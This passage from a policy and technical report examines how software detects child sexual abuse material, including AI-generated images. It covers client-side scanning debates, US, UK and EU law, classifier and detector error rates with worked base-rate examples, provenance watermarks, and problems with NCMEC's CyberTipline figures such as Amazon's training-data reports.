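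Most cryptographers who have taken a public position disagree. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argues that scanning on the device amounts in practice to bulk interception spread across every phone. The encryption stays intact, but software controlled by someone other than the user scans the message first. The paper also warns that a government could press a company to add other material to the list, that users could not check what was on it, and that attackers could study the software because it would be on their own phones. Apple's withdrawn plan for its customers' photo storage met the same objections. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, also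 campaigns against it.

False matches matter more at this scale. At the error rate from Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's portrait tests, with a list of a million hashes and the stricter threshold, a messaging service that carried a billion portraits a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them. Ordinary traffic would produce fewer, but still some. If the app only refuses to send the picture, the user is annoyed. If it reports the user, somebody may have to explain a family photograph to the police. Blocking without reporting is much easier to defend, but it gives investigators no lead.

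The strongest objection is that governments could extend the list, and better hashing cannot prevent that. But a check limited to known images would also do little about generated ones. It would allow matching in encrypted messages, but with the same limits, so on the hypothetical figures it would stop about four times as large a share of old material as of new. Extending the check to unfamiliar pictures would catch more, but software would then be judging everyone's private photographs, which makes the privacy objection considerably stronger.

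Other services can read what their users upload but choose not to check it. Some of these companies lack the staff to review matches, and others object on principle or do not care. Where they operate determines what they are allowed to do and whether anyone can make them do more.

### What the law requires and permits

U.S. federal law requires companies to report CSAM they know about but expressly does not require them to look for it. Since 2024, a large service that knowingly fails to report more than once can be fined up to $1 million. A company that never scans seldom learns of anything it must report, so the rule puts a heavier burden on companies that do scan. Congress has a constitutional reason not to require scanning. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, and courts have generally treated a company's own scanning as a private search. If the law ordered companies to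 scan, defendants could argue that the companies were acting for the government without a warrant, and judges might throw out the evidence.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it, with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's codes of practice, in force since March 2025, recommend hash matching for large services with a medium or high risk of abuse images, and for high-risk file-sharing services of any size. Companies may use other measures if they can show that these meet the duty. The Act does not let the codes recommend such scanning for private messages. A separate power allows Ofcom to order a company to use accredited technology to find CSAM, including in private messages, but ministers said in 2023 that Ofcom could do so only where this was technically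 feasible. The dispute over upload checks on encrypted services is partly about whether that condition can be met.

In the European Union, companies have needed permission to scan private messages. The 2002 ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages, and since December 2020 it has covered messaging apps and webmail. In 2021, the EU passed a temporary exception that let companies keep scanning messages voluntarily, and later extended it to 3 April 2026. Parliament rejected another extension in March 2026 by 311 votes to 228, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s child safety laws require collecting the data its privacy laws forbid*, and the exception lapsed.

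The lapse did not end scanning. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that Catherine de Bolle, director of the EU police agency, expressed grave concern a week before it took effect. But Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* reports that on 4 April, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would continue. That probably kept most of the scanning going, though without a clear legal basis. The exception applied to messaging and webmail, so the lapse had little effect on public posts or on the checks that image generators run on their users' uploads.

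Parliament and the member governments restored the permission in July. In a first vote on 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the governments' text and 276 voted against rejecting it, according to European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 2nd reading* (2026). Rejection needed an absolute majority of 360, so the text survived, and Parliament amended it to exclude encrypted messages. The governments gave final approval on 23 July. They accepted the amendment for the temporary rules only and left open their position on a permanent law, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026), a summary by a civil-society project on digital policy.

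The new permission, set out in the European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), runs until 3 April 2028 and excludes any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to rule out checking images on upload, since the app would be scanning a picture it was about to encrypt. A person must confirm material not previously identified as abuse before a company reports it, but this is not required for matches with a verified list. Companies must also publish the error rates of the technologies they use, with the first reports due within six months. Those reports may provide some official figures on the false matches that researchers have been arguing over.

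There is still no permanent law. The Commission proposed one in May 2022, but a sixth round of talks ended in late September 2026 without agreement on private messages (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming (adults approaching children online for sexual purposes). Others would leave out grooming or allow searches only for known images. Parliament wants to limit searches to known material and particular users, with approval in advance. Under Parliament's rules, companies could not legally search private messages for new generated images, even if the user were a suspect.

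The dispute over encryption reopened in early December. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026), an article on the German site netzpolitik, describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, to drop the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association says this could allow scanning on users' devices. Negotiators have set a deadline of 8 December, and if they miss it, the temporary permission stays in force.

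Few companies voluntarily scan messages in the EU, even with permission, and permission alone will not bring in services that have decided against scanning. Reuter, citing a Commission report, lists five companies that scan voluntarily: Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers.

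## How software tries to recognise images no one has seen

Software that looks for images on no hash list has to estimate what a picture shows, so it can wrongly flag an innocent photograph that resembles no listed image. Companies were already using such software to look for new abuse photographs before image generators became common, and they now rely on much the same tools for generated images.

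### Classifiers trained on confirmed abuse images

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort things into categories. Its developers give it many confirmed abuse images and many lawful ones, and adjust its internal settings until its answers agree with the labels. The trained classifier gives each new picture a score, usually between 0 and 1. Each company decides how high a score must be before a moderator sees the file, much as it chooses a match threshold for hashes. The score is not the probability that the picture is illegal, which also depends on how common illegal pictures are on the service.

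Thorn sells a widely used classifier as part of Safer, a detection product for online platforms. It trains the classifier on confirmed abuse data, including material from NCMEC's CyberTipline. Google has built its own classifier and also offers it to other organisations.

Vendors publish much more about volume than about accuracy. Thorn's *Today, the internet is Safer* (2026) reports that Safer's customers processed 415.4 billion files in 2025. Classifiers flagged 3.84 million of these as possible new CSAM, and hash matching found another 1.46 million. Thorn does not say how many of the flagged files moderators confirmed. If the classifiers scanned every file, their false alarm rate was at most about one in 108,000 files, even if every file they flagged was innocent. But some customers may have used hash matching alone, and Thorn does not say how many.

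The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) collects reports from five companies that scan private messages in the EU. Microsoft had too little data to calculate an error rate. The other four gave error rates, but none is for an image classifier alone. Google's 2024 rate of 0.54% covers only hash matching, where reviewers rejected 10 of 1,834 flagged items. Yubo's rates, 20% for 2023 and 13% for 2024, combine new CSAM with grooming, which made up 3,742 of its 4,484 cases in 2024. Both companies' rates are the share of flags that were wrong. Researchers more often quote the share of innocent pictures that software flags, which is usually far smaller for the same system.

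German prosecutors have measured that second rate. Vera Wilde, a researcher at the Charité hospital in Berlin, describes their work in Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*. The central cybercrime unit in North Rhine-Westphalia ran research classifiers on seized material and found that they wrongly flagged 5% to 7% of it. The unit had tuned them to miss as little as possible, because overlooking evidence on a suspect's computer is worse than checking a few extra holiday pictures. Some false alarms were easy to understand, such as a baby in a nappy, but others were pictures of flowers.

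Researchers call this kind of mistake shortcut learning. A classifier picks up whatever separates the two sets of training pictures, which may be a colour, a texture or the quality of the camera. Training doesn't require it to use the features that a lawyer would look for. This also makes it hard to predict how a classifier will treat generated images. Realistic ones should share many features with photographs, but a new generator may also produce pictures unlike anything in the training set. Thorn's totals do not separate generated files from photographs, so they don't show how classifiers treat generated images.

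### Estimating age and sexual content separately

Another design uses two models. One estimates whether a picture is sexual, the other estimates whether anyone in it is a child, and the system flags pictures that score highly on both. Developers can train each model on lawful material, such as adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children, so they need little or no access to abuse images.

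Both estimates must be right for the software to catch an image. If each model caught 90% of what it should and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 81%. The number of false alarms depends on the service. On a site for adult pornography, nearly every picture is sexual, so flagging depends almost entirely on the age estimate. An age model that mistook 1% of adults for children would flag 10,000 of every million pictures there. Models cannot tell for certain from a picture whether someone has turned 18, and many abuse images do not show a face.

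*Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024), from the Polish research institute NASK, is the closest thing to a public test of such components on real abuse material. It compares a classifier that judges the whole picture with methods that first locate people or body parts. The whole-picture classifier did best, with 90.17% accuracy, after the researchers added neutral pictures and adult pornography to its training set. That figure is the share of right answers about sexual content on a mixture of pictures the researchers chose, and results would be very different on a service where illegal images are extremely rare.

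In July 2026, Thorn (2026) added three optional classifiers to Safer, which separately estimate nudity, apparent maturity and sexual content. They label files that Safer has already flagged, so that moderators can start with the most severe. The labels follow a scheme from INHOPE, an international association of hotlines, and Interpol's developer community supported the work. Thorn published no accuracy figures with the launch.

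### Comparing faces and places

Face-recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. An analyst can compare a face in a new image with the faces of known victims and get a ranked list of candidates. Investigators compare places in a similar way, because the same wallpaper or bedspread in two sets of pictures can link two cases. These comparisons are particularly useful for new images of a known victim like Olivia, which match no hash but still show her face.

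The published tests used other kinds of pictures. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a review from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a study of synthetic faces in six systems. In every system, software matched synthetic faces to real people in the training data. When reviewers checked the matches, they found that some pictures had no visible face, and they disagreed that the faces in others were alike. Skin marks, hand veins and tattoos can identify people in photographs, but it is unclear whether a generator copies them reliably.

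A large collection makes chance matches more likely. As a hypothetical example, if a database held 30,000 known victims and software wrongly matched one pair of faces in a million, about 3% of searches for a child who was not in it would still return a candidate. Software can also miss true matches because children's faces change quickly. Even a correct match does not show that the victim is in danger now, because somebody may have used old recordings of an adult survivor to generate a new scene.

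### Why outsiders can't check the figures

Researchers normally test a detector on a public collection that its maker has not used for training. No such collection of CSAM exists, because holding one would be a crime for almost everybody. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, describes what different groups may do with the material, mainly from a US perspective. Hotlines and police may hold it and train software on it, but police often lack the money or expertise. AI developers can usually get hashes but not images. In some cases they may convert abuse images found on their own platforms into embeddings and train a detector on those.

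Hotlines can also give outside developers limited, secure access. NASK's researchers, for example, wrote software that ran on an isolated server holding the images, but never had direct access to them. This keeps the images where they can lawfully be held, but the researchers can't open a misclassified picture to see what went wrong. NASK therefore saw value in the body-part methods, which were less accurate but easier to interpret.

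Everyone else has to use substitutes, such as adult nudity or lawful pictures of children. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) provides one collection for testing whether software can detect a child in an image. Mai and colleagues warn that good results on substitutes may not carry over to real abuse images, and that nobody yet knows which substitutes are good enough. Vendors also have a reason to keep test details private, since publishing a detector's signals would show offenders what to avoid.

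Section 111 of the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government authorise organisations to test whether an AI system can produce CSAM. As of November 2026 the scheme was not yet running, and it is written for testing generators, so it may not help someone who wants to test a classifier. The United States has no equivalent.

Wilde thinks there is a more basic problem than access. She argues that testers can measure a hash system's errors because they know which images are on the list, but nobody can supply the correct answers for images that no one has assessed. This overstates the difficulty, because analysts keep assessing new images. IWF analysts recorded nearly 450,000 abuse images in 2025, and a hotline could run last year's classifier on this week's discoveries before using them for training, then count how many it caught. Measuring false alarms is simpler, since a vendor could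 let a university run its software on millions of lawful pictures. Wilde is right, though, that no test can cover kinds of picture that nobody has found yet, including the output of next year's generators.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a classifier with excellent test results can produce mostly false alarms when illegal images are rare. In a hypothetical example, a service receives 100 million uploads, of which 1,000 are illegal. Its classifier catches 95% of the illegal images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so it flags 950 illegal images and about 100,000 legal ones.

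It finds 950 illegal images and misses 50. It also flags 0.1% of the 99,999,000 lawful uploads, which is about 100,000 pictures. Only 950 of roughly 101,000 flags are right, or 0.94%. In general,

**share of flags that are right = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)**

where *p* is the proportion of uploads that are illegal, *r* the proportion of illegal images caught and *f* the proportion of lawful images wrongly flagged. When *p* is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on how *f* compares with it. For half the flags to be right, *f* has to fall to about one in 105,000.

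This is why a buyer can learn almost nothing from a claim of "99.9% accuracy", as Shenkman and colleagues argued in 2021. The hypothetical classifier is 99.9% accurate, but software that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate on the same uploads.

The table shows the effect of each change when the company alters one part of the system at a time. The stricter threshold catches 80% of illegal images and wrongly flags 0.001% of lawful ones. The narrower search covers a million uploads from accounts that other users have complained about, which include half of the illegal images. Reviewers confirm 98% of the illegal images they see and wrongly confirm 1% of the lawful ones.

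| Hypothetical system | Illegal images found, of 1,000 | Lawful images wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Stricter threshold | 800 | about 1,000 | 44% |
| Narrower search | 475 | about 1,000 | 32% |
| Original classifier, then human review | 931 | about 1,000 | 48% |
| Stricter threshold, then human review | 784 | about 10 | 99% |

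The stricter threshold misses 150 more illegal images. The narrower search spares 99 million uploads from scanning but leaves out 500 illegal images. Reviewing every flag from the original classifier at ten seconds each would take about 280 hours, nearly all of it spent on innocent people's pictures, and the abuse images among the flagged pictures can traumatise reviewers. A company that combined the stricter threshold with review would have only 1,800 pictures to check. The 99% figure is probably too optimistic, though, because the pictures that software misclassifies, such as photographs of young-looking adults, are also hard for people to judge.

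CSAM can be rarer on real services than in the example. Microsoft told the Commission that 0.00027% of the items it processed worldwide in 2024 were CSAM, about one in 370,000. LinkedIn found one CSAM image among more than 24 million images and videos from the EU. These shares count only what the companies found, so the true shares are higher. At Microsoft's rate, about one in 390 of the images flagged by the hypothetical classifier would be CSAM.

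The setting also explains how German prosecutors can tolerate a false alarm rate of 5% to 7%. If a tenth of the 100,000 files on a seized drive were illegal, and a classifier caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 6% of the rest, 64% of the files it flagged would be illegal. The same classifier would wrongly flag six million of the 100 million uploads. Yubo's 13% looks good for a similar reason. It covers cases that moderators examined on an app popular with teenagers, where grooming is probably much more common than abuse images in ordinary email.

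### Abusive and generated are separate questions

A classifier for abuse imagery estimates whether a picture shows the sexual abuse of a child, while a detector of generated images estimates whether software made or altered the picture, whatever it shows. A generated picture of a sunset should score low on the classifier and high on the detector, and a photograph of real abuse should do the reverse. Many public discussions call both "AI detection", which hides the difference.

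A service removes a picture, and in most cases reports it, if the picture is abusive. A UK service that treats realistic generated images like photographs does not need to find out which kind it has before removing one. The origin matters more afterwards, when police use it to judge whether the child pictured may need rescuing and investigators use it to look for the tool or account behind the image. Prosecutors may also need to know the origin, because some laws treat an image differently when it shows no identifiable child.

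Neither program determines whether a real child is involved, which is often what matters most. A fake made from a schoolgirl's photograph is AI-generated but still shows a real victim. Kale and colleagues point out that when an offender has edited part of an existing abuse image, investigators may struggle to tell whether it shows current abuse, a survivor whom police have already found, or something invented. Even if a detector correctly finds signs of AI in such a picture, the abuse may have been real.

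### How well software spots a generated image

Detectors of generated images look for traces that a generator leaves, such as unusual noise patterns or repeated textures, or for physical mistakes in the scene. Some are small programs trained only for this task. People also use general AI models that can read images, whose output sometimes includes an explanation. Detectors usually output a score or a verdict of "real" or "fake".

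Most published tests use ordinary pictures, and results depend heavily on which ones. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Ant Group and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, tested 24 detector set-ups on 638 real photographs and 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online, mostly with news stories and public claims. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 systems, five of them commercial, on 79 fakes and 21 real photographs chosen because they were difficult.

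| Detector | Test | Fakes caught | Real photographs called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (general model) | Yu and colleagues | 60.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (general model) | Yu and colleagues | 40.5% | 1.7% |
| FakeVLM (specialist model) | Yu and colleagues | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| PE-518 (small trained detector) | Yu and colleagues | 22.8% | 1.7% |
| Neural Defend (commercial) | Deshmukh and colleagues | 98.7% | 14.3% |
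| Reality Defender (commercial) | Deshmukh and colleagues | 83.5% | 9.5% |
| Hive (commercial) | Deshmukh and colleagues | 30.4% | 0% |

The commercial figures are uncertain because the test had so few real photographs. Misclassifying one of them changes the last column by almost five percentage points, and a detector that misclassified none could still have an actual false alarm rate of 13%. Hive scored a random fake higher than a random real photograph 90% of the time, but at the standard cut-off of 0.5 it caught fewer than a third of the fakes. A lower cut-off would have caught more.

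A good laboratory score may not carry over to images in circulation. PE-518 averaged 95% balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of fakes caught and the share of real photographs accepted) across eight older test collections. On the circulating images it scored 61%, where guessing would give 50%. At least three quarters of the 24 set-ups accepted 37% of the fakes as real. Most detectors also missed small edits to photographs whose originals they had correctly accepted.

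Detectors are less reliable on poor-quality images. In tests in *REALIS* (2026), distorting the pictures cut the average chance that a detector would rate a generated image as more likely to be fake than a real one from 79% to 60%. Training pictures also affect accuracy. *SSAFE* (2026) compared detectors trained on four different sets and tested them on recent photographs, many from smartphones. One detector accepted only 29.7% of these as real, while another accepted 98.3%, although its training set was the smallest.

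General models can compare news pictures with reported events, but they would lose that advantage on an image of an unknown child in an unknown room. When Yu and colleagues tested models on a fake of the Hollywood sign on fire, Kimi K3 rejected it partly because the sign had survived the wildfire, while GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it because the light and terrain looked right. Captions also helped, as Gemini's catch rate fell from 78% to 60% when Yu and colleagues cropped 126 fakes out of their posts.

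These detectors' "generated" labels are also less reliable when generated images are rare. Generated pictures made up about 1% of the abuse images that IWF recorded in 2025. In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 abuse images, 100 of them generated, a detector with Gemini's results would correctly label 60 as generated and wrongly label about 155 real photographs. More than seven in ten of its "generated" labels would be wrong. If half the images were generated, 97% of those labels would be right, but 2,000 generated images would still pass as photographs. It would therefore be reckless to postpone a search for a child because of such a label, though it might be reasonable to use the label to help order a queue.

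### Provenance marks and what they prove

Some generators label their images when they make them, so that software can later identify the images as AI-generated. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for signed labels. A camera, generator or editing program records how it made or changed a file, adds a cryptographic hash of the content and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public certificate, and if someone has since altered the picture, it no longer matches the hash. The label is stored as metadata, so it is lost when a website strips metadata or someone takes a screenshot.

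An image generator can embed a watermark in the picture itself by making many changes too small for a person to notice, in a pattern that the corresponding software can detect later. Google's SynthID works this way. A watermark can survive some ordinary resaving that would remove a signed label. Yu and colleagues relied on such marks for some of their test images, which looked like plausible photographs but in which fact-checkers had found an invisible watermark.

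Deshmukh and colleagues note that both methods depend on developers choosing to use them, and neither helps with unmarked pictures already in circulation. A genuine mark is strong evidence that a particular tool was involved, but its absence means very little because most photographs have no mark and many generators don't add one. Marks are less secure with open-weight models because the user controls the software. Studies disagree about whether fine-tuning removes a watermark.

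Watermarks can still help in a criminal case. If police find a marked image on a seized computer, Mai and colleagues explain, the watermark can show which model produced it and help distinguish someone who created images from someone who downloaded them. It doesn't identify the person who ran the model, so investigators also need other evidence, such as saved instructions or the model itself on the same machine, or a hosted provider's logs. Developers can also use watermarks to learn that their model is producing abuse imagery and look for the fault.

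An AI tool's mark on an image cannot establish that no child was harmed. The tool may mark a real photograph after altering only a corner of it, and a mark that covers the whole file does not show which part is new. Kale and colleagues want developers to build marks that record which part of a picture was changed. Until such marks are common, investigators who find a mark on an abuse image still have to ask whether the image was made from a real photograph.

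## What happens after an image is flagged

Police can do little with a flagged image until they know who uploaded it, when and from where. In the United States, the process of gathering that information starts with the company's report to the CyberTipline, which NCMEC has run since 1998. NCMEC then passes the report to whichever police force seems best placed to act. Since 2024, companies must also report child sex trafficking and attempts to entice children online.

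NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files. The public sent about 170,000 of the reports and companies sent the rest. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but only about 300 sent reports that year. Five of those sent more than three quarters of the total, so a single company's reporting habits can distort the national figures.

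### What makes a report usable

Companies largely decide what to put in a report. Federal law sets no minimum, as Senate Judiciary Committee chair Grassley (2026) noted in a letter to NCMEC. A good report identifies the account and includes the file and the IP address (the number of the internet connection) used for the upload. Police can then ask the internet provider whose connection it was. More than 10% of the reports companies sent in 2025 lacked enough information for NCMEC to work out where the offence had happened.

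NCMEC classes a report as a referral if it gives police enough to act on, usually user details, imagery and a possible location. It classes a report as informational if the company sent too little information, or if the image has gone viral and NCMEC has received it many times. For 2025, it counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. Together these exceed the number of reports it received, perhaps because NCMEC counts a report again when it goes to a second agency.

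If nobody at the company has looked at the flagged file, NCMEC and US police need a warrant to open it, according to The Decoder's *Using AI to detect and report child abuse material*, and getting one can take days or weeks. Constitutional law treats a company's scanning as a private search, so police may repeat what the company's staff did but need a judge's approval to go further, though some appeals courts accept a hash match in place of an employee viewing the file. A moderator who checks a match therefore saves investigators time as well as catching mistakes.

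In April 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee published NCMEC's complaints about eight companies that together sent 81% of the 2025 reports (*Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, 2026). Only 4% of the dating app Grindr's 111,000 reports contained location information. Police gave feedback on some of Snapchat's reports and found more than 80% of those unusable. More than 90% of the 135,000 reports from X.AI, which makes the Grok chatbot, were unusable at first because they contained so little information about the user. X.AI resubmitted them all with more detail after NCMEC complained to its sister company, X Corp. Meta (2026), which sent nearly 11 million reports, wrote to Senator Grassley that it was disappointed by NCMEC's description of its reporting.

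### How NCMEC picks out urgent cases

NCMEC's staff cannot look at every file, so they try to look at each one only once. An analyst labels a file with the type of content, the child's estimated age and details such as violence, and software recognises the file if it arrives again. Recognising repeats lets analysts concentrate on newer pictures, which may show abuse that is still going on. Of the 29.4 million images that companies sent in 2025, just under half were unique, as were 28% of the 26.3 million videos. Analysts labelled 14.6 million files that year.

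NCMEC marked more than 53,000 reports in 2025, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. It finds these through notes from companies, internal alerts and its staff's reading of chats and files. Grassley's letter cites testimony from another NCMEC official that puts reports about children at imminent risk at more than 1,400 a day. That is over half a million a year, so the two counts must use different definitions.

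The process can be very fast when the report is good. *Testimony of Staca Shehan* (2026), given to a Senate subcommittee, describes a report NCMEC received in February 2026 with pictures of the abuse of an infant boy. Staff judged the pictures to be new, and the metadata pointed to a possible home in Louisiana. Within five hours of NCMEC's referral, state investigators had identified the baby and arrested the offender.

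Generated images interfere with this way of sorting because a system that brings new abuse to an analyst's attention will also bring new fakes.

### What the 1.5 million figure contains

NCMEC says it received 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* explains that a report counts if AI was connected to the exploitation in any way, so the total includes chats and other activity as well as generated images.

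| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Suspected CSAM that Amazon found in training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies said they found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file with a written prompt | 30,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, no written prompt included | 145,000+ |
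| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what kind | 133,000+ |

The rows add up to about 1.43 million, and NCMEC doesn't explain the remaining 70,000 or so. It also publishes a figure of 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material, the sum of the 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000. Only the 7,000 clearly concern finished images. The 145,000 are hard to interpret because "engaging with" an abuse file could mean asking a model to make it worse or merely uploading it, and without a prompt nobody can tell which. In more than four fifths of the reports outside Amazon's (these 145,000 plus the 133,000 unclear ones), it isn't clear what the user was doing.

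Excluding Amazon's AI division, reports still rose roughly tenfold from 2024 to 2025. The division sent 30,759 of the 67,000 reports in 2024, so other companies and the public sent at least 36,000. In 2025 they sent between 330,000 and 400,000. Some of that increase must come from AI companies that began scanning and reporting, so it does not measure how much misuse of the tools grew.

In June, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked NCMEC for a more detailed breakdown of reports for each year since 2023. The request included how many reports contain material that refers to a generative AI product, and how many of the AI-linked reports made available to US police concerned CSAM, enticement or trafficking.

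### Amazon's million reports

For half a year, Amazon's reports were mistaken for evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images. In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline saying that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet. About 380,000 of them came from Amazon. Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* says that the newspaper added a correction a day later, stating that the figure also covered attempts to make such images. The correction was still wrong about most of the reports. A press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

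The explanation came in January 2026 from a Bloomberg investigation, which Malaysia's Star newspaper republished as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data*. Amazon had gathered material from outside sources, including the public web, to train its models. Before using it, the company compared hashes of the files with a database of known abuse material, removed the matches and reported them to NCMEC. A spokesperson said that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had also deliberately set an over-inclusive match threshold, which produced a high percentage of false positives.

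The reporting form made the mistake easy because it had a single checkbox marked "Generative AI". According to the technical documentation, a tick means that the company believes the file is AI-generated. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, had interviewed NCMEC and several companies about the form a year earlier and found that companies ticked the box for other reasons too. Her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that a tick could mean a new generated image, a text prompt asking for one, a known image that someone uploaded with a prompt, or a known image in training data. She wanted NCMEC to redesign the form so that a company could say which, and to correct the public misunderstanding, which she thought was a poor basis for policy.

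NCMEC replied within a day. It said it was in the early stages of a multi-year modernisation that would allow more detailed reports, but that any form is only as useful as the information companies choose to enter. Amazon's reports had contained neither the files nor their hashes, and NCMEC had learned of the false positives only a week earlier.

Amazon said it could not supply the missing details because of how it had obtained the data. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company also says that when it set up this reporting channel in 2024, it told NCMEC the reports would not be actionable. NCMEC told Grassley that an Amazon representative had said the systems were designed not to keep information about the content or the user.

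Amazon then had people check the matches, and in April 2026 it told Grassley that reviewers had confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 items as CSAM (Amazon, 2026). The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon withdrew those reports. NCMEC's 2025 total of 1.5 million includes the withdrawn reports, and without them it would be about 400,000.

Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If that means at least two billion, its software wrongly flagged at most one item in 1,800, but abuse material was so rare that only one flag in 250 was right. At ten seconds each, checking every flag before reporting would have taken about 3,000 hours. That is a lot of distressing work for reviewers, but not much for a company of Amazon's size. US law penalises companies that fail to report, while a wrong report has few consequences for them, so they have an incentive to report every flag.

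Pfefferkorn blames both organisations, but Amazon deserves more of the blame. It knew what the reports were and could have ended the confusion with a sentence or two in public. Its claim that it had no useful details looks weaker because by April it had found web addresses for at least some of the confirmed images. NCMEC was at fault for publishing a total for months without saying that the reports could mean different things. Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, which may have made a public complaint awkward, although an NCMEC official did criticise the company on the record to Bloomberg.

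Pfefferkorn went too far in concluding that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume". She relied on a remark by Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon had come in "really, really small volumes". NCMEC's later breakdown contradicts McNulty's remark if it applies to every AI-linked report, so she was probably talking about training data. Few reports clearly involve a finished generated image, but many involve people using AI on abuse files.

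*Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), from the Senate Judiciary Committee, summarises a letter in which NCMEC said reporting had improved by August 2026. Amazon now has people confirm matches from the public web before it reports them, and its reports include the file and its source address. xAI now includes the user's details and any image-generation prompt. The company says it also sends IP addresses and session data and keeps them for 12 months. The prompt is particularly useful to investigators because it can show whether the user started from a photograph of a real child.

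### Who labels a file as generated

NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. Companies labelled just over 11,000 in the same period, although the reporting form has let them do so since October 2023. Amazon's million reports probably don't appear in the companies' count because they contained no files.

The 14-to-1 ratio shows that police could not rely on companies to tell them which files were generated. NCMEC presents it as evidence that its own staff identify such files at a much higher rate. That is fair, but companies may have recognised many of these files and left them unmarked, particularly if software filled in the form. Many of the files may also have come from social networks or storage services, which did not make the images and may know no more about them than NCMEC does. An AI company that reports its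 own user's output knows that the file is generated, so failing to mark it is much harder to excuse.

The 158,000 figure is a poor estimate of how much generated material there is. NCMEC has not published how often its labels are right, and staff who label files by appearance will miss the most convincing fakes. They may also mislabel heavily filtered photographs as generated. The figure is tiny beside the 61.8 million files that arrived in 2025 alone, but that could be because generated files are rare or because staff recognise only a fraction of them.

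### Looking for a child who may not exist

To find an unknown child, investigators start with any identifying details in the picture. In September 2025, NCMEC used the logo on a sports uniform to trace one boy to a middle school in Oklahoma. It found a girl in Pennsylvania after analysts read what looked like a company name and phone number on her T-shirt. Shehan says NCMEC began tracking more than 11,000 new cases in 2025 and had enough clues to refer more than 9,400 of them to police for victim identification.

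The clues are less reliable in a generated image. In a school photograph that a nudify app has altered, the uniform is real and leads to a real child, who needs help even if nobody has touched her. If someone has generated a known child's face in an invented bedroom, only the face is evidence. An altered copy of an old recording may lead police to a woman in her twenties, like Olivia. In a wholly synthetic image, every clue is false, and an analyst could spend days looking for a school that does not exist.

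The IWF's *Harm without limits* warns of searches wasted on children who don't exist and of real children being missed, but gives no figures for either. Missed children are almost impossible to count, because if police dismiss a photograph as fake, nobody discovers that the child was real. Wasted searches would be easier to record, and police could publish how many of their cases turned out to involve no real child.

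Until there are better ways to tell real images from generated ones, it is sensible to assume that a child is real unless something other than the look of the picture shows otherwise. IWF's rule for recording an image as AI-generated already works roughly this way. Its analysts can spot some fakes by recognising the victim, but only if they already know the child. Assuming that the child is real protects real children but leads to more searches for children who don't exist, and these will increase as generated images become more common and more realistic.

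The same uncertainty can help a defendant, who may claim that a photograph of real abuse came from a generator. The IWF says such arguments are limited so far, though courts already face disputes about synthetic media.

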